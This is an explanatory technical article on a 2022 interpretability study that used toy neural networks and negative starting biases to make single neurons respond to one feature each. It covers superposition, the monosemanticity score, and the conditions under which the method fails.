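# Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models: how training choices change what single neurons respond to

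## What is a monosemantic neuron, and how did the 2022 study measure one?

A monosemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to only one property of the input. Each neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the results, adds a learned constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is a single number called the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron responds only when its total is positive.

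Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. They would like neurons to be monosemantic because they could then label each neuron individually and interpret the weights between them. Some neurons can be labelled this way. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that fire for curved edges at one particular angle. A property that a network may represent internally, such as a curved edge at a particular angle, is called a feature.

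Other neurons in the same network are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. Neuron 4e:55, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visual element common to them all. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features, which nobody can consider separately.

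In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) asked whether training could make a network's neurons more monosemantic, mainly by starting the biases at negative values. They used small networks and artificial data so that they could check each neuron individually.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore fit in far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread across several neurons. The drawback is interference, in which the presence of one feature makes others with overlapping directions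 seem faintly present too. Interference is a small problem if most features are absent most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were constantly present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

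Shortly before, Jermyn had co-written a paper on the same problem, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022). It treats a layer of neurons as having limited capacity to divide among features, each of which receives between zero and one dimension. In this model, the best allocation gives each of the most important features its own dimension, gives the least important features none, and has the rest share.

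They also pointed out that superposition is only one cause of polysemantic neurons. Two neurons can represent two features without any overlap and still both respond to both features, if the features' directions run diagonally between the neurons' axes. Having enough neurons for every feature therefore does not guarantee that the neurons will be monosemantic.

### Three strategies

Elhage and colleagues were motivated by safety. A complete list of a network's features would greatly help someone trying to show that the network will never deliberately deceive people. In a network without superposition, whose features line up with its neurons, the list of neurons is that list. They saw three ways to get such a list.

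One approach is to create networks that have no superposition. In their own toy networks, this took only L1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the neurons' activations, which favours few active neurons. It also raised the loss, the error that training reduces. They expected a large increase in loss for language models, because so many features of text are extremely rare. A language model may represent a person whose name makes up less than a millionth of its training text, and giving each such person a separate neuron would take an enormous number of neurons. They thought a different design might make this possible. Computing power limits the size of a model more than the number of neurons does, so a model that runs only a fraction of its neurons on any given input could have many more of them for the same computing power.

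Another way is to extract the features after training without changing the network, so its performance stays the same. The researcher records activations on many inputs and looks for a large set of directions such that each recording is a sum of a few of them. This is called dictionary learning or sparse coding.

The last approach is a hybrid that trains a network with somewhat less superposition, then extracts the features from it. Elhage and colleagues argued that training should settle at an amount of superposition where a small change barely affects the loss, since otherwise training would keep adjusting the amount. So it should be possible to reduce superposition at least a little with almost no increase in loss.

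*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* describes one of the attempts to create readable networks outright. Training can end in many different local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. Jermyn and colleagues tried to choose more readable networks from among minima with about the same loss, rather than accept a higher loss for readability, as the L1 penalty requires.

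The 2022 study has several ties to Anthropic, the AI company, though it lists no affiliations. Schiefer was a core contributor to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which lists its authors' affiliations as Anthropic and Harvard. Chris Olah, that paper's corresponding author at Anthropic, suggested one of the 2022 study's three tasks and the comparison with L1 regularization. Hofvarpnir Studios provided the computing. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, describes Hofvarpnir as a nonprofit that aims to build a computing cluster for academic safety researchers, and names Nova DasSarma, who works at Anthropic, as a co-founder.

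That does not make it an Anthropic paper. Jermyn, who designed the toy model and did most of the experiments and writing, listed the Flatiron Institute as an affiliation on the capacity paper of the same year. At some point he also received $19,231 from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for independent alignment research. Hubinger was at Anthropic by January 2023, according to a footnote in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues. According to the same footnote, the research for that work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Eleven months after the toy-model paper, Jermyn and Schiefer were both co-authors on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which reported work at Anthropic that tried dictionary learning on a small language model.

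### The toy model

The artificial data imitate three properties of the text used to train language models: there are more features than the model has input dimensions, each feature is rare, and some are much rarer than others. A sample is a list f of N = 512 numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The default is ε = 1/64, so on average 512/64 = 8 features are present. Most runs make all features equally frequent. Others make the frequency of feature i proportional to i^−1.1, a power law roughly like that of word frequencies in natural language.

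The network never receives f itself. A fixed matrix P of random numbers first squeezes the 512 entries into d = 64, and the network's input is

x = P f

Each feature is now a direction in a 64-dimensional space. The 512 directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere. A sample that contains only features 3 and 90 will also appear to contain a small positive or negative amount of feature 200 when measured along that feature's direction. Jermyn and colleagues thus deliberately put superposition into the input, and the network has to handle it.

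The network has two layers:

h = ReLU(L₁ x + b)

y = L₂ h

L₁ is a matrix of weights connecting the 64 inputs to k neurons, b holds one bias per neuron, h lists the neurons' activations, and L₂ is a second matrix of weights that turns the activations into the output y. (L₁ is unrelated to L1 regularization.) Training adjusts L₁, b and L₂ to reduce the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, while P stays fixed.

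The 2022 design adds to the earlier toy model a layer of neurons whose size the experimenter can set. In the basic network of Elhage and colleagues, the nonlinear units were at the output, one for each feature, so their number could not vary independently. The compressed middle layer had no nonlinear function, so one can rotate it, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that behaves identically. No coordinate of such a layer is special, so it makes little sense to ask whether one is monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues also tried a ReLU on the middle layer, but when the layer had biases, training made them positive, which kept the layer in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. In the 2022 design, the compression happens outside the network, in P, and the neurons have to separate features from interference.

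The toy network has k = 1024 neurons by default, two for every feature, whereas Elhage and colleagues assumed that real networks have far more useful features than neurons. Having more neurons than features makes the experiment clean, because a shortage of neurons cannot explain any polysemantic ones, but it also makes the toy network an easier case than a language model.

Jermyn and colleagues trained such networks on three tasks. They picked tasks in which it is clearly useful for the network to represent the 512 features.

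The main one is the feature decoder, where the goal is to recover f from P f. This is a standard problem in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics about reconstructing a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller set of measurements. The loss is ‖f − y‖², the squared error summed over all 512 features.

The random re-projector, which Olah suggested, receives P f and must produce Q f, where Q is a second fixed random matrix that also compresses 512 numbers into 64. No feature has its own slot in this output, so a neuron that responds to one feature cannot just be copying the output's layout, as it might be in the decoder.

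The absolute value task requires computation on the features. The experimenter draws two samples, f₁ and f₂, and gives the network P(f₁ − f₂). The network must output the absolute value of each entry of f₁ − f₂. Elhage and colleagues had used absolute values for the same purpose, since a ReLU network can compute them simply, using one neuron for the positive side of a number and another for the negative side. That takes two neurons per feature, or 1,024 for the whole list, and the 2022 runs of this task had twice that many (k = 2048).

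### The score r

To grade a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation for each. Write F_j for the sample in which feature j has strength 1 and everything else is zero, and h(F_j) for the neuron's activation on it. The score is the largest of these activations divided by their sum:

r = max_j h(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h(F_j)))

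The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. The max(0, …) in the sum discards negative activations. ReLU never produces any, but the team also tested GeLU, a smoother function that can output slightly negative values. In the absolute value task, where some neurons respond to negative inputs, the team replaced h(F_j) with h(F_j) + h(−F_j).

A neuron that fires for feature 17 and for none of the other 511 has r = 1, because its largest activation is also the sum of its activations. A neuron with activations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three features, and zero for the rest, scores 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. One that fires equally for all 512 scores 1/512, or about 0.002, the lowest possible score for a neuron that fires at all.

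Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if r was above 0.999. They called the exact threshold arbitrary, but it is strict. A neuron with an activation of 1 for its main feature and 0.01 for one other scores 0.990 and fails. In a network with 1,024 neurons, the scores showed a sharp spike at exactly 1, so the threshold picked out a distinct population. Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in language models seem to respond to only one thing, judging by their strongest activations, but also respond weakly to others. Because r includes these weak responses, a strict threshold helps exclude such neurons.

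The test misses responses to combinations of features because it presents one feature at a time, whereas a real sample contains about eight. Suppose a neuron's weights give it an input of 1.0 from feature A and 0.3 each from B, C and D. With a bias of zero, its score is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. With a bias of −0.4, B, C and D are each too weak to make the neuron fire on their own, so only A does and the score is 1. But B, C and D together at full strength give an input of 0.9, which is enough to make the neuron fire without A. So r = 1 means that no other single feature can trigger the neuron, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "monosemantic" suggests. The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes to the output.

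The larger limitation is that computing r requires a complete list of the features. The experimenters have one for the toy model because they wrote it, but no such list exists for a real network, and Elhage and colleagues gave this as their reason for studying toy models. They also had no definition of "feature" that satisfied them, so they provisionally defined it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Olah and colleagues had to assemble seven lines of evidence to argue that the curve neurons of InceptionV1 really detect curves, including artificial test images and a set of weights they wrote by hand to imitate the neurons. They still could not rule out that something else, on rare occasions, makes those neurons fire.

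## Can training choices make neurons monosemantic without raising the loss?

Training choices can make neurons monosemantic without raising the loss in the toy model, at least when the network has more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues first noticed that a higher learning rate produced more monosemantic neurons at about the same loss. They then saw that those neurons had negative biases and tried giving the network negative biases from the start.

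### Changing only the learning rate

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

In the first experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained feature decoders that differed only in learning rate. Each had 1,024 neurons and 512 equally frequent features, and the biases started at small random values averaging zero. Each training step used 8,192 freshly generated samples, so the networks could not lower their loss by memorizing earlier samples.

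The networks reached nearly the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those fired for more than half of the 512 features. Higher learning rates produced far more monosemantic neurons. In the network trained at the highest rate, 513 neurons were monosemantic, about half of the total. Of the 512 features, 503 had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that narrowly missed the cutoff, with scores between 0.9 and 0.999.

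The paper calls the losses "indistinguishable" in its list of findings, but the caption of its opening figure reports a slightly lower loss at higher learning rates. Either way, the monosemantic networks performed no worse than the polysemantic ones. If the polysemantic networks' loss really was a little higher, they may be slightly worse solutions that small steps failed to improve, rather than equally good alternatives.

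The same pattern appeared when some features were much rarer than others. In those runs the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues attributed this to the rarest features, which take a long time to learn and barely affect the average loss.

They did not explain why the learning rate has this effect, but two papers from around the same time suggest possible reasons. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found that large steps lead networks to use fewer active features per input, even with no penalty on activations. In their account, large steps make the weights bounce between the two sides of a valley in the loss. The loss stalls while the randomness of training shrinks whatever is not needed to fit the data. For a layer of ReLU neurons, they conjectured that this favours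 neurons that fire on as few training examples as possible. A neuron that fires rarely could still respond to several rare features, so this is not quite monosemanticity.

The other paper, *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022), deals with the biases directly. It studied a task in which each input is a signal with one nonzero entry, positive or negative, plus random noise. The network has to output the sign of that entry, and a negative bias helps by blocking the noise. In a simplified network where all neurons shared one bias, starting at zero, the bias hardly moved at learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025 but clearly fell at 0.0025. Ahn and colleagues calculated that the bias should start to fall at a learning rate of 8π/d², where d is the input dimension. For their d of 200, that is about 0.0006, which fits the experiment.

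Their explanation is that noise leaks into the output in proportion to A × g(b). Here A is proportional to the sum of the network's two output weights, one positive and one negative, and g(b) is the average amount of noise that gets past a ReLU with bias b. Training can stop the leak by bringing A to zero or by lowering b. With small steps, A reaches zero and training stops lowering b. With large steps, A keeps overshooting zero, back and forth, and b falls a little further each time.

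Something similar may have happened in the 2022 toy model, where interference acts as the noise. But Ahn and colleagues used a classification task and plain gradient descent, whereas Jermyn and colleagues minimized squared error with LAMB, a more elaborate training algorithm. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in both setups.

### Are the solutions in separate basins?

Two networks with the same loss may sit in separate basins, with higher loss everywhere between them. They may also be joined by a path of constant loss, in which case a network could move gradually from polysemantic to monosemantic without its loss rising. Jermyn and colleagues "weakly" believed that the basins were separate. They argued that if a level path joined the solutions, training should keep drifting along it after the loss had levelled off, and the number of monosemantic neurons should keep changing.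 In most runs that number settled instead. The runs with rare features were an exception, but the network was still learning those features, which gives another explanation for the late change.

This evidence is fairly weak. The learning rate was scheduled to fall to zero, and weights stop moving once the steps are small enough, whether or not there is a path along which the loss stays level. The large batches of fresh samples also kept the randomness of each step low, which made the weights less likely to drift.

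In an online discussion of the paper, a reader proposed a more direct test, for mode connectivity. Two trained networks are mode-connected if a continuous path of low loss joins their weights. The simplest check is along the straight line between them, mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), a paper on when such lines exist, researchers widely take low loss along the whole line to mean that two solutions share a basin.

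The test has to match up the two networks' neurons before averaging their weights, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The neuron for feature 17 might be number 5 in one network and number 800 in the other, so averaging position by position would mix neurons that respond to unrelated features. The reader suggested Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders one network's neurons to match the other's.

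The authors replied that they had looked into the idea but not run the test. They were wary because others had debated whether the Git Re-Basin results replicated, and the results seemed sensitive to the optimizer and learning rate. Their caution was reasonable at the time. *BUMP* (2026), a paper on the same kind of test, notes that Git Re-Basin at first worked only for networks that had layer normalization and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Other researchers later extended the result to networks without normalization, such as the toy model.

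Low loss along the line would have been strong evidence against separate basins. High loss would have been less conclusive, because a curved low-loss path might still exist. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) cites work from 2018 that joined independently trained networks by simple low-loss curves. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) treats it as a common empirical observation that two such minima are very likely to be connected. Separate basins would therefore be the more surprising outcome, although the loss need not be constant along a low-loss path.

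The authors suggested another check: add a penalty that pulls the weights of one solution towards the other, and see how strong it must be before the network switches. The reader pointed out that this more or less assumes the basins are separate. Whether they are separate would matter to anyone hoping to convert a polysemantic network after training, since a path between them along which the loss stays level would offer a way to do it. It matters less for choosing a better starting point, which only requires that different starts lead to different solutions.

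### How chance can mix features

Training can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are two neurons for every feature. One later explanation is that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, to distinguish it from the kind that a shortage of neurons forces on a network.

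They described the model behind the idea in an earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. The network passes N features through a middle layer of k neurons and back out, and has to reproduce its input:

y = ReLU(W Wᵀ x)

The model uses the same weights W to map into and out of the middle layer, has no biases, and has k at least as large as N. Each training example contains exactly one feature at full strength. Training also applies an L1 penalty to the middle layer's activations, which can be negative because that layer has no ReLU of its own.

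At the start, every feature has a small random weight to every neuron. Training strengthens each of a feature's weights in proportion to its current size, while the penalty reduces them all by the same fixed amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and the others shrink to zero. The threshold rises during training until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

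In a layer of k neurons, any two features have a 1/k chance of starting with their largest weights (in absolute value) on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training moves at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, both features can stay, because sharing the neuron causes no error. For example, if the neuron's activation is 1 for dogs and −1 for airplanes, a dog makes the "airplane" output −1, which the final ReLU turns into zero, the correct answer.

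About half of all collisions are of this harmless kind, and there are roughly N²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

N²/2 × 1/k × 1/2 = N²/4k

Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons matched the formula well. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to remove polysemanticity. With 512 features, as in the 2022 study, the expected number would not fall to one until the layer had about 65,000 neurons.

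One reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together. If dogs and airplanes sometimes shared an image, their activations would cancel and the network would make errors, so training would push the network to separate them. The reader expected that polysemanticity would then fall a great deal, perhaps to zero. The authors replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that the work establishes the mechanism in simplified settings and shows that it occurs in trained models. They conclude that polysemantic responses alone do not reveal what caused the mixing.

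This mechanism fits the polysemantic networks of 2022 poorly. Their neurons typically fired for most of the features rather than two, and a ReLU neuron cannot use a negative activation to represent a second feature. But in those networks too, the starting weights can determine which solution training reaches, even when a better one is available. Lecomte and colleagues also concluded that adjusting the training process might remove such mixing without changing the network's design. They suggested duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy would take over one feature.

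### Starting with negative biases

Jermyn and colleagues had already found a different way to push neurons toward monosemanticity. When they sorted the neurons from their first experiment by monosemanticity, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had moderately positive biases. The neurons in between had biases close to zero and small weights, so they contributed little to the output.

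This was only a correlation, and the negative biases might have been a by-product of whatever made the neurons monosemantic. In the next experiment, Jermyn and colleagues changed the biases directly by subtracting 1 from each starting bias, so that they averaged about −1 instead of zero.

That shift is large compared with the signals the neurons receive. At the start, a neuron's weights have random signs, so the contributions of the features in a sample partly cancel. The size of their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of features present, and so with √ε, where ε is the feature frequency. At the default ε of 1/64, √ε is 0.125. A signal of about that size is far too small to overcome a bias of −1, so no neuron fires.

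A network in this state cannot learn, because the gradient is zero for the weights in both layers. All the activations are zero, so changing the second layer's weights doesn't affect the output. Slightly changing the first layer's weights doesn't affect it either, because the input to every ReLU stays below zero.

To get training started, Jermyn and colleagues applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which pulled them steadily towards zero even when the gradient was zero. The biases rose from −1 until some neurons fired on some samples. Those neurons then had gradients and could learn normally. The researchers switched the decay off for the last half of the training steps so that the finished network would be a minimum of the original loss.

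With this procedure, networks reached highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, including very low ones that had previously given mostly polysemantic neurons. A small group of polysemantic neurons remained. The loss was comparable to that of networks trained without the procedure, or slightly better according to the opening figure's caption. The earlier correlation had suggested that negative biases early in training help produce monosemantic neurons. These results are much stronger evidence for that, because the researchers set the biases themselves.

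Jermyn and colleagues also varied the starting bias to see how negative it had to be to produce monosemantic neurons, using five feature frequencies from 1/16 to 1/256. The threshold was roughly −√ε at each frequency, or −0.25 for the most frequent features, −0.125 for the default and about −0.06 for the rarest. With starting biases more negative than that, between 30% and 50% of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. The exact value made little difference, presumably because the decay brings the bias up through the same range. With less negative biases, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped rapidly.

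In networks of this size, making 50% of the neurons monosemantic is enough to give every feature its own neuron.

The paper does not derive why this procedure picks out single features. One intuition is that a slowly falling threshold lets the strongest signals through first. Suppose a neuron's random weights happen to favour feature 17. As its bias rises, it will tend to fire first on samples where feature 17 is strong. It has a gradient only on the samples where it fires, so it mostly learns from examples of feature 17, and its response to that feature grows. With a bias near zero, the neuron would instead fire on about half of all samples from the beginning and learn from a mixture of their features. This fits the −√ε boundary, since a threshold smaller than the typical signal would exclude little. This explanation is still a guess, and the experiments did not track individual neurons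 as they started to fire.

The procedure also worked when features followed a power law, and with GeLU in place of ReLU, though GeLU required more careful initialization. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, close to the lowest point of the GeLU curve. The initial weights also had to be small enough that the signals did not overwhelm the bias. The researchers tried several more elaborate ways to adjust the biases, including one based on how often each neuron fired, but none did better than simple weight decay.

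### Comparison with L1 regularization

An L1 penalty on activations is the more standard way to get sparse activity. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with penalties of various strengths and compared them with a network that had negative starting biases and no penalty. The negative-bias network was about as monosemantic as the best L1 network. Its loss was comparable or, according to the figure's caption, lower.

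The paper describes the L1 networks in this comparison as starting with biases that averaged zero, but its table of training settings lists a shift of −1 for the same batch of runs. If the table is right, those networks used both methods, and the comparison is weaker evidence of what L1 can do alone.

The two methods work in different ways. With L1, training minimizes

task loss + λ × (sum of activations)

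where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too large, performance suffers, and if it is too small, the neurons stay polysemantic. Negative starting biases leave the task loss as it is and change which of its minima the network reaches. The setting that needs care is the rate of weight decay. If the biases decay too fast, more neurons end up polysemantic, and if they decay too slowly, training takes a long time. Jermyn and colleagues did not regard the methods as rivals and noted that one network could use both.

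L1 reduced polysemanticity here, while Lecomte and colleagues found that it can preserve it, probably because the setups differ. In the 2022 networks, a polysemantic neuron that fires for most features adds to the sum of activations on nearly every sample, so the penalty pushes training to replace it with neurons that fire less often. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, a feature produces a total activation of about 1 whether it has a neuron to itself or shares one with a feature of the opposite sign, so the penalty is the same either way. The penalty also holds the feature's other weights at zero, so training has no easy way to move the feature to an unused neuron.

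Even there, L1 does not create the mixing. The middle layer has no ReLU, so without the penalty nothing would tie features to individual neurons, and the authors expected every neuron to have some weight for every feature. The penalty removes most of this mixing but leaves the pairs of features that happened to start on the same neuron with opposite signs.

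## What do the trained networks compute, and when does the method fail?

The highly monosemantic decoders estimate each feature's strength with one or two dedicated neurons, and a small group of polysemantic neurons slightly corrects every output. Jermyn and colleagues found this by splitting a trained network into neurons with positive biases and neurons with negative biases, which roughly separates the polysemantic neurons from the monosemantic ones. They then gave the network samples containing a single feature, varied its strength from 0 to 1, and plotted how much each group contributed to that feature's output.

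### One or two neurons per feature

The decoder receives only a feature's apparent strength, which is its true strength plus interference from the other features in the sample. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64 = 0.125. At the default frequency of ε = 1/64, about eight features are present, and the average square of their strengths is 1/3, so a rough estimate of their typical combined interference is 0.125 × √(8/3), or about 0.2. Any given feature is absent from 63 samples out of 64, so an apparent strength of 0.2 is usually interference.

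Under squared error, the best output is the feature's average true strength across all samples that look the same to the network. That average is close to zero for weak signals. For strong signals it is a little below the apparent strength, because the feature may still be absent.

A single ReLU neuron can only approximate this curve with two straight lines that meet at a kink. The neuron outputs zero until the signal is strong enough to offset its negative bias, and then its output rises linearly. In the network trained at ε = 1/64, the kink came at a strength of about 0.4. Above that point, the output rose quickly towards the true strength but stayed below it. Because the approximation has only one kink, it is too low or too high over much of the range.

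Some features had two neurons, which allowed a second kink in the output at about 0.8. The output is zero at first, rises steeply between the kinks, and then follows the true strength closely, so the second neuron does not duplicate the first.

An example with invented slopes shows the difference. For a feature of strength s, suppose the monosemantic neurons contribute

one neuron: 1.3 × ReLU(s − 0.4)

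two neurons: 1.7 × ReLU(s − 0.4) − 0.8 × ReLU(s − 0.8)

| True strength | Output with one neuron | Output with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

A slope of 1.7 all the way up would give 1.02 at full strength, which is too high. Above an input of 0.8, the second neuron reduces the slope to 0.9, so the first can rise more steeply in the middle of the range.

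When features were rarer, at ε = 1/256, the kinks fell to about 0.3 and 0.6 and the outputs came closer to the true strengths. An average sample then contains only two features, so the same rough calculation gives interference of about 0.1, half as much as before. The first kink fell by only a quarter, perhaps because each feature is also four times less likely to be present, so a weak signal is less likely to indicate a real feature. The two networks also had different rates of bias decay, so feature frequency was not the only thing that changed.

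### The remaining polysemantic neurons

With an input dimension d of 64, even the most monosemantic networks still had exactly 65 polysemantic neurons at every learning rate shown. They had 33 when d was 32, and 130 when d was 128.

These neurons are hard to interpret individually, but when one feature is present, their combined contribution to its output starts very near zero and rises in an almost straight line. The slope is between 0.09 and 0.16 for most features.

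A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so ReLU neurons can produce a straight line if their inputs stay positive. The positive biases keep the inputs positive. The outgoing weights make the biases nearly cancel in the output, so together they add less than 0.005.

Because the ReLUs have so little effect, Jermyn and colleagues could treat the group as a single linear map from the 512 true features to the 512 outputs. They computed this map by multiplying the compression matrix P, the weights into these neurons and the weights out of them. The map's singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks its input along different directions, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. The map therefore keeps some directions at almost full size and deletes the rest. The number of directions it keeps, its rank, cannot exceed 64 because the network's input has only 64 dimensions,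 so using more than about 64 neurons would gain nothing.

The paper does not explain why the slopes lie between 0.09 and 0.16, but they are what one would expect if the map is an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of its input that lies in a 64-dimensional subspace and removes everything else. Each diagonal entry of the map's matrix is the slope for one feature. In an orthogonal projection, these entries add up to the rank, so their average is

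64 / 512 = 0.125

This is the middle of the reported range. According to Shi and colleagues, an orthogonal projection is also the best linear decoder when all features vary equally and independently. The projection alone would recover only about an eighth of each feature's strength on average. The monosemantic neurons supply most of the rest.

Jermyn and colleagues think the linear map serves to add a small amount to each output, in proportion to the signal's strength. A weak signal is probably interference but might be real, so the best output is slightly above zero, while the monosemantic neurons alone give zero. With a slope of 0.125, the linear map raises the output in the example above from 0 to 0.025 at a strength of 0.2. At full strength, it raises the two-neuron output from 0.86 to about 0.99.

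They could not explain why the number of these neurons is always slightly above d. One possible reason is that the biases must cancel. If 64 neurons produce a map of rank 64, their sets of outgoing weights must be linearly independent, so the biases can cancel exactly only if they are all zero. A 65th neuron removes this restriction. This argument gives a minimum of d + 1, which matches the counts of 65 and 33 but is one below the count of 130. Nobody has tested this explanation.

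The highly polysemantic networks remain unexplained. Their neurons fire for too many features to be correcting interference between particular pairs. The researchers looked for the algorithm by reordering the neurons and features, comparing the neurons' responses, holding neurons at fixed activations, and presenting several features at once, but none of this revealed it. They did not analyse the networks trained on the other two tasks in the same way, though they expected this to help with the absolute value task.

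### Too few neurons

The method works best when there are more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues kept the number of features at 512 and compared the losses of decoders of different widths, trained with and without negative starting biases.

With 16 to 128 neurons, the two kinds of network had indistinguishable losses. The networks with negative starting biases did slightly worse with 256, 384 and 512 neurons, but better with more than 512.

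These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that the decoder can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. That is true of the narrowest networks, but in those with 256 or 384 neurons, the more monosemantic decoders had a slightly higher loss. Negative biases did make a large share of neurons monosemantic in networks with fewer neurons than features, which did not happen in networks without those biases.

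The loss fell as networks got wider until there was about one neuron per feature, then levelled off. The number of monosemantic neurons kept growing with width, but their share of the total peaked at one neuron per feature. The researchers suspected that longer training would raise this share in the widest networks. Their tentative explanation for the overall pattern is that a dedicated neuron for each feature is the natural solution to this task, and that networks use polysemantic neurons when they have too few neurons for that.

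### Too many features at once

Monosemanticity also depends on how many features each sample contains. It was highest at a feature frequency of about 1/32, when the average sample contained 16 features, and declined as features became more common. When samples contained about 128 features, twice the input dimension, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

Compressed sensing suggests why. Recovering a sparse list exactly from d measurements requires d to be at least proportional to

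Nε × log(1/ε)

where Nε is the average number of features present. Beyond that point, only approximate recovery is possible, so it is not surprising that training finds a different algorithm. The formula leaves a constant factor open. If the factor were 1, with natural logarithms, the required d would be about 33 at a frequency of 1/64, 55 at 1/32 and 89 at 1/16. The actual d of 64 would then stop being enough just beyond the observed peak, though the true factor could be different.

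Shi and colleagues say this guarantee applies to decoders that solve an optimization problem for each input. They give no general formula for a linear map followed by a ReLU, so a small network might reach its limit sooner. As features became more common, the polysemantic neurons gradually grew in number and strength while the monosemantic ones faded.

Very rare features cause a different problem, which is easier to fix. The network learns them so slowly that the decay removes most of the negative bias first, and slowing the decay helped.

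### Harder tasks and other activation functions

The random re-projector behaved much like the decoder. With negative starting biases, it had roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates.

The method worked less reliably on the absolute value task. Several networks remained largely polysemantic despite a starting bias of −1, and they had higher losses than the monosemantic ones. Either a higher learning rate or slower decay of the biases made the networks more monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues think the method was less reliable here because this task takes longer to learn. If the biases rise too fast, they leave the useful range before the neurons have specialized.

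The right rate of decay therefore depends on how quickly a network learns its task, which is hard to know in advance. The researchers called their method "somewhat fragile" for this reason. They suggested adjusting the decay separately for each neuron, or tying it to how fast the other weights are changing. Another option is a penalty that pulls the biases towards a negative value throughout training. In preliminary experiments, these penalties produced more monosemantic networks than starting with biases around zero, but the best penalty strength was unclear.

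The activation function matters too. GeLU was more sensitive than ReLU to the starting bias. The team also tried SoLU, a softmax-based function that Anthropic researchers had designed to make neurons easier to interpret, but it behaved so differently that the team stopped without a clear result.

### The cost of extra neurons

Even if wider layers help, they require more computation because each added neuron normally connects to every input and output. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by keeping only a random set of connections, fixed before training. Removing even a modest share of the connections raised the loss considerably, and fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

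The random choice of connections may have been part of the problem. In an online discussion of the paper, the authors mentioned preliminary results from a method that repeatedly removed the smallest weights and opened new connections elsewhere, keeping the number of connections constant. This method did much better than fixed connections.

Later work found other ways to choose the connections. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a fully connected network, then split each neuron into several that divided its inputs among them. They removed enough weights to keep the number of nonzero weights unchanged. In one test, the network had to recognize whether any of eight groups of four inputs was fully switched on. A network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting them into 16 raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group of inputs stayed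 together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

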